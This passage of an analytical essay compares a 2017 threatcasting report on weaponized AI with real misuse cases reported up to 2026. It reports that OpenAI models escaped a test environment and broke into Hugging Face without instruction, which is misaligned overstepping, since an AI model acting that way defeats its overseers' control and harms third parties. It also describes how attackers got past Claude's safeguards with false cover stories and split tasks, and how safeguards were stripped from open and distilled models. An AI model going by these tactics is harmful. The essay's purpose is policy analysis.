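The Threatcasting Lab later turned to other subjects. Its *Information Disorder Machines* dealt with stories that an enemy spreads to confuse and divide a society, and a report on information warfare followed (Threatcasting Lab, 2020). *Looking for trouble in all the right places* (ASU News, 2021) covered a study of digital weapons of mass destabilization. One scenario in the study includes a pandemic, a dispute between state and federal authorities, and troops who restrict travel between states.

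The closest successor to the 2017 report is *Microtargeting Unmasked* (Lindsay, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which the Secret Service and the Army Cyber Institute sponsored. Gregory Try, who had taken part in the Tempe workshop and was by then the Secret Service's chief strategy officer, wrote the foreword. Microtargeting means using personal data to aim messages at particular people. Lindsay and colleagues expected enemies to use it to disgrace, extort or even help kill important officials, and to go through an official's relatives and friends when they couldn't reach the official directly.

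They cited research showing that a few Facebook "likes" could predict a person's sexual orientation or political party, which was better evidence than the 2017 stories that merged data can expose secrets. They also proposed programs to restore victims' reputations, which might have given Harriet a reason not to obey the gang. They were more careful about influence, noting that experts still dispute whether Cambridge Analytica, the firm that took millions of Facebook users' data, had much effect on voters in 2016.

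It is unclear whether the Threatcasting Lab still runs workshops. Its website remains online, but the latest dated study seems to be *Cyber Competition in the Indo-Pacific Gray Zone 2035* (Lentz, Brown and colleagues, 2024). That study came from the Army Cyber Institute and the University of Texas at Austin, not from Arizona State. Jason Brown, who contributed to that study and the microtargeting report, had been an Army participant in Tempe.

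### Criticisms of scenario work

The most useful criticism comes from *The Rise of the Futurists*, which does not mention threatcasting. In it, the political scientists Montgomery and Nelson (2020) examined the use of fictional scenarios to plan for AI and other new technologies. They accepted that nobody can calculate the probability of many AI threats, and that planners who consider only probable events may ignore something like the September 11 attacks. Scenarios can help with this. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, showed that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would come into conflict.

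Readers can still supply their own probabilities when none are given. Montgomery and Nelson described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a simple one, even though each added condition can only make it less likely. In Harriet's story, the gang has to get into Apple's servers, find the affair, locate her, frighten her into helping, and finish before the bank intervenes. If each step had an even chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole plan would work about 3% of the time.

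Vanatta and Johnson anticipated some of this criticism. They wrote that threatcasting is "not a crystal ball" and, like Johnson in 2016, relied on the aggregate. This is a fair answer about Harriet, since a gang could blackmail a bank employee in many other ways. But it depends heavily on how the lab found its patterns. Four researchers studied the workbooks separately for 30 days so that a dominant personality would not sway the others. Then they met for one day and settled on "the three most interesting threats". Working separately was a sensible precaution, but an interesting threat may be neither likely nor especially harmful. The 2017 report therefore doesn't show that surveillance and coercion is a greater danger than a less interesting threat the team passed over.

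Other parts of the method are meant to control bias. Vanatta and Johnson chose a ten-year horizon because it outlasts most political administrations, bosses and current projects, so participants don't have to defend them. The dice help too, and moderators question anything implausible. Vanatta and Johnson also suggested checking later whether the flags, or warning signs, had appeared on time, perhaps with software that searches the internet for them.

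The flags are too vague to make that a real test. Gill's group listed economic incentives to develop AI, the spread of powerful technology to private companies, and a host country with plenty of money but little expertise. The first two were already under way in 2017 and would occur in almost any future, including one without a robot army. Nolan Hedglin, a West Point cadet who had been at the workshop, tried to be more exact in his 2018 thesis, where he began turning one threat future into a computer simulation of users, attackers and defenders to find out which countermeasures worked. It was a proof of concept, and such simulations still require someone to estimate how the attackers behave.

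Montgomery and Nelson also warned that frightening stories make people confuse what is possible with what is probable, and that planners can fix on one scenario even when they have several. They cited a study that found that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND, a research organization, in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Planning for this unlikely event encouraged keeping missiles ready to launch at once, which made an accidental war more likely.

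Practitioners see the emotional force of stories as an advantage. The futurist in Farsight's *How futurists use science fiction to model future threats* said that dark material provokes a reaction that a research paper would not, and Vanatta and Johnson made their novella because busy leaders will read four pages. They are probably right about that, but a leader who reads only *Engineering a Traitor* has seen one scenario, chosen for its effect on soldiers, which is the situation Montgomery and Nelson worried about. Grounded Curiosity's *Getting the Future Wrong* gives a better reason for using stories: since nobody can predict the future, planners should see as many different futures as possible. The full set of 22 workbooks does this much better than the novella. Many of its stories are also quite ordinary, so the common complaint that futurists prefer exotic disasters applies less to this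 workshop than to most.

Another objection is Thomas's warning at the workshop about missed opportunities. He compared the danger to that of investors who think too much about taxes and neglect their returns. Johnson and colleagues responded by mentioning the medical uses of nuclear physics and asking companies to follow each harmful scenario with one in which the same algorithm does good. But in the workshop's exercise, participants had to describe threats and did not have to weigh the benefits lost by defending against them. For example, a hospital that gave up its AI adviser after reading "Trust Fall" would be safe from that attack, but its patients might be worse off.

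### Two reports from the same period

Matt Chessen's *The MADCOM Future*, which the Atlantic Council published in September 2017, argued that AI would let propagandists produce persuasive messages automatically and tailor them to each person. MADCOM stands for machine-driven communications. Chessen's argument overlaps with the story of Ba Wei, the student whom a Chinese program manipulates. Because his paper dealt only with propaganda, it could explain the tools and their effects in much more depth than the workshop could, since the workshop also covered dirty bombs and garbage collection.

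*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others, is closer in scope and became far better known. It also used invented scenarios, but it covered only about the next five years and divided the threats into digital, physical and political ones. Brundage and colleagues left out accidents and mass unemployment, so their paper would not have covered Harmony or James, the Houston sanitation worker. This made it narrower, but they were always clear about what they meant by an attack.

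The two reports differ most on openness. Johnson and colleagues wanted companies and universities to share more of their AI research, and hardly considered whether some of it should stay private. Brundage and colleagues asked researchers to think about misuse before publishing, and suggested that they might sometimes assess the risks first or share a system only with selected users.

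## The scenarios and proposals compared with events up to December 2026

The workshop set its stories in 2027, so it is too early to say that any of them failed to happen, and a threat that has not appeared may still appear. The stories were warnings without probabilities, and one event that resembles a story does not show that the story was likely. It is fairer to break the stories into steps, check which ones people have carried out, and ask whether the 2017 proposals would have helped.

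Most of the detailed evidence comes from AI companies that caught people misusing their products. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sees little of what people do with its competitors' models, and it published its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Evidence like this can show that a kind of misuse has happened, but not how often. Blackmail is especially easy to miss, because both the victim and the blackmailer want to keep it secret.

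### Surveillance and coercion

Criminals have used AI for extortion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organizations in about a month, including health-care providers and emergency services. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, chose which files to steal, used financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally higher.

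This resembles the first half of the story about Harriet Downs, the bank programmer, in which an AI gathers secrets and finds where people are vulnerable to pressure. But the gang in the story needed Harriet's access to the bank's systems, while this criminal was already inside the victims' networks and wanted money. An attacker whose AI can break into a network has less need to coerce an employee. Claude did draw up "profit plans" that included extorting individuals whose data the criminal had stolen, but Anthropic did not report that anyone carried out that part.

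Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. This is the best-known figure for the share of work done by AI. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

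The percentage measures effort, though, and people still chose the targets and made the main decisions. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

The spies also had to use manipulation in this case, but they manipulated Claude rather than a person. They told it that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless on their own. The 2017 workshop had imagined attackers slowly corrupting an AI through its training data, as in "Trust Fall". These spies only needed a false story, which worked at least until the length of the campaign exposed it.

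The closest match to the 2017 threat is a more recent operation that Anthropic found. The operation, which apparently served the Chinese government, was trying to recruit informants on armed units in Syria made up of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China. The operator collected messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then used Claude to turn them into profiles of people who might be open to an approach because they had money trouble, missed their families or had lost faith in their cause. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, where Chinese security services could pressure those relatives.

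The operator then contacted possible informants and offered to pay them. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator did not know, translated the replies as they came in, and played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. It refused several other requests, including some for covert interrogation.

In the Syrian case, AI helped assess and approach potential recruits as well as find them, which is more than David Gioe, the former CIA officer, had expected. But the company suspected that a human case officer was waiting to take over, and it did not say whether anyone accepted the money. The case doesn't settle Gioe's main doubt, which was whether an algorithm could judge a recruit's reliability.

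Another Chinese operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Its templates included headings for each person's scandals and *zhuashou*, a Communist Party term for leverage over someone. Johnson and colleagues had presented this kind of search for a person's weakness as an emerging danger.

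Some smaller details of Harriet's story have also come true. In the story, her gang stole video from the servers that supported her glasses. In 2026 a Russian espionage group, which used AI at every stage of its work, exploited flaws in camera-streaming services to watch live video from people's cameras.

The victims are less like the ones the workshop imagined. Harriet and Rahul, the Air Force major, matter to their blackmailers because of the systems they can use at work. Most of the people in the surveillance cases that Anthropic described are dissidents, exiles or members of minorities, and the government watching them is often their own:

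- In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can produce a file on any phone number without asking for a court order.
- An Iranian organization claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to help analyze 155,216 tweets, and the analysis picked out 39 opposition accounts.
- A user linked to a Chinese police academy got Claude to list ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Claude had refused an earlier version of the request.

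These governments can use police to coerce people, so they do not need to know a secret about them. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. All the surveillance cases involved models less powerful than Anthropic's best, so this surveillance did not require better models.

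The story of Ba Wei, the Chinese student in Oregon, is therefore closer to later events than Harriet's. It concerned a government's reach over its own people abroad, and in 2026 a Chinese security bureau was using Claude to find the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. But the program in Ba Wei's story mainly steered her behavior, while most of the real operations involved watching people and writing reports about them.

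There is still no evidence of mass blackmail of insiders. None of these cases involves an AI discovering an employee's secret that is then used to threaten the employee into betrayal. Attackers seem to have found easier ways to get inside help, such as North Korea's practice of getting its own people hired. Anthropic found North Koreans using Claude to win and keep remote programming jobs at technology companies, although they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without it. Their salaries were meant to help fund the country's weapons programs.

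Deception is another way. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian campaign that had used ChatGPT. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians set up a fake research center and hired people in Latin America, who apparently did their research in good faith. This is closer to *Engineering a Traitor*, the later graphic novella in which an officer unknowingly harms his own side, than to any of the 2017 blackmail stories. Deception is also safer for the operator than blackmail, because people who don't know about an operation can't report it to the police.

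### The AI weapons factory

Johnson and colleagues expected an AI weapons factory to need few raw materials and to be almost impossible to identify from outside. They were wrong about the most advanced models. Companies train these in huge data centers, with specialized chips that only a few manufacturers can make. Outsiders can photograph the buildings, follow the chip sales and estimate the electricity use. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Such a policy makes sense only if someone can count the chips and a rival can't easily do without them.

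But a weapon maker does not have to train its own model. Many developers publish theirs for anyone to download, and Perrigo (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that these open models were about three to six months behind the best closed ones. Users can sometimes remove the safeguards. The Malian surveillance system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it.

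A laboratory can also copy a stronger model by collecting its answers and training its own model on them, which developers call distillation. This is a normal research technique, but Anthropic accused several Chinese companies, which compete with it, of using it on its Claude models without permission and on a very large scale. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July 2026, many through fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, counting a country's chips will underestimate what its laboratories can do, since copying takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

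Several weapons projects support the other half of the 2017 argument, that such work can pass as ordinary business. A small freelance team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The design allowed a drone to choose a target, including a person, and detonate without human approval. The team had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs, so an inspector who looked at those eight would have found a software business.

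A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of a software team to develop guidance for rockets and missiles. One copy of Claude wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session would reveal the project. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the requests.

The group had to build and fire a rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the engineers went back to Claude to ask why. AI had replaced some of the programmers, but the group still needed metal, fuel and a test site, all of which another country might detect. "The AI Weapons Factory" raises a similar concern, that people would notice a manufacturer making tanks without seats.

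Nobody in Tempe seems to have foreseen that an AI company might act as an inspector. In the past, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators pieced together evidence of weapons programs from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic could see some of the software being written because the engineers were using its computers, and this gave a much earlier sign of a weapons program than a centrifuge or a launch would.

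A careful engineer can also avoid leaving evidence in a rented model. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. A Chinese researcher ran a private model alongside Claude while writing software to plan attacks on air defenses. The software's default scenario had 12 targets in Taiwan. Johnson and colleagues were looking for one set of indicators, but chips, rented models and rocket parts each reveal only part of the work.

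### Careless destabilization

In July 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, the company's models broke into Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. According to Perrigo, the models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and used a previously unknown weakness to get in. No employee had told them to break in, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it for several days.

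OpenAI called this the most severe activity of its kind that it had found from its models in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable strategies because they were trying to solve hard tasks.

The Hugging Face breach involved no hostile state and apparently no hostile person. The 2017 definition of weaponized AI still covers it because the definition includes the words "intentionally or otherwise". *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* left out accidents and would have excluded it. Johnson and colleagues had used "careless" for the habit of noting a problem without correcting it, and the word seems reasonable here. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging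 Face breach*, OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

Still, they were thinking mainly of whole societies, and a break-in at one company is a much smaller event. The break-in is closer to the fear of losing control that Sam Harris had described to the workshop. The participants wrote very few stories about that fear, and usually gave the AI an owner with a motive.

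The break-in also counts against the theme of slow attacks. Johnson and colleagues had wondered whether quick attacks would still be possible in 2027, and by 2026 criminals were regularly carrying them out. Anthropic tracked associates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. The associates went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours.

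Secrecy still matters to attackers, as the workshop participants thought, but achieving it no longer has to be slow. The Russian group that watched people's cameras had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, rewrite the software until it went undetected. A defender who expects an intruder to spend months preparing may not notice the intrusion until after the data has been stolen.

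These cases provide less evidence of the job losses that workshop participants feared, although AI has replaced some intelligence workers. A Chinese intelligence office dealing with religion shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, where an AI assistant helped produce thousands of investigations a month.

A Chinese company behind more than 20 dating apps divided the work between AI and people differently. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people, most of whom presumably thought they were flirting with a human. The company hired people for video calls and other tasks the AI could not do, and had about one real profile for every three artificial ones. In both cases, AI took over much of the routine work and left some jobs for people. Two such employers are a poor guide to unemployment in general. Johnson and colleagues also expected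 an enemy to recruit or incite people who had lost their jobs, and neither case involves that.

### The proposals

Some of the 2017 proposals now have partial equivalents in law, though nothing suggests that lawmakers took them from the report. "The New Dogs of War" proposed that anyone approached by a country or group about using AI for harm should disclose it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws also require developers to publish safety frameworks in advance, but only developers must report incidents, and only after something has gone wrong. Neither law would require a bank programmer to report a blackmailer, or a consultant to report a government that wants to watch its citizens.

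Anthropic's threat reports are closer to the original idea in one respect. Anyone who asks Claude for a missile guidance program has, in effect, approached the company about using AI for harm, and the company tells the authorities and the public about some of these people. But it does so voluntarily, and only when it recognizes that a request is harmful. The Yemeni engineers hid their purpose from Claude, much as Gill's friend at the university hid his from Gill.

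SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, specifically employees who report dangers at AI companies. "The New Dogs of War" instead proposed whistleblower programs to stop gangs from blackmailing people.

Chip export controls come closest to the proposed registration of AI hardware. They depend mainly on who is buying and where, and they give a government little information about what the buyer does with the chips afterward. Johnson and colleagues also wanted rules on how people could use the hardware, which would require continued checks after the sale.

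Lawmakers have considered "kill" switches too. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it. Companies can already cut off a customer's account, which works as a kill switch as long as the model runs on the company's computers. In Mali, cutting off the consultant's account stopped the design work but left the finished system running. Klein told Axios that other users had moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards or bans became too much trouble.

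AI companies also use AI systems to monitor other AI systems for misuse and misbehavior, much as Johnson and colleagues proposed, but these monitors still miss a lot.

The proposal to share more AI research is now the most contested. After the Hugging Face break-in, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open tools for cyber defense. Many of them had just signed a letter asking the US government not to ban open models, as Perrigo reported. Johnson and colleagues would probably have sympathized, since they thought open research would help the United States more than its enemies. The Malian system is a good argument against openness, because open models are one way for a government to keep its surveillance running after an AI company refuses to help.

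The proposed international organization does not exist. On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. So far this is a plan for negotiations, with no inspectors or penalties. Governments would also have to enforce any such agreement, and in Mali, Iran and China the people using AI against citizens worked for the government.
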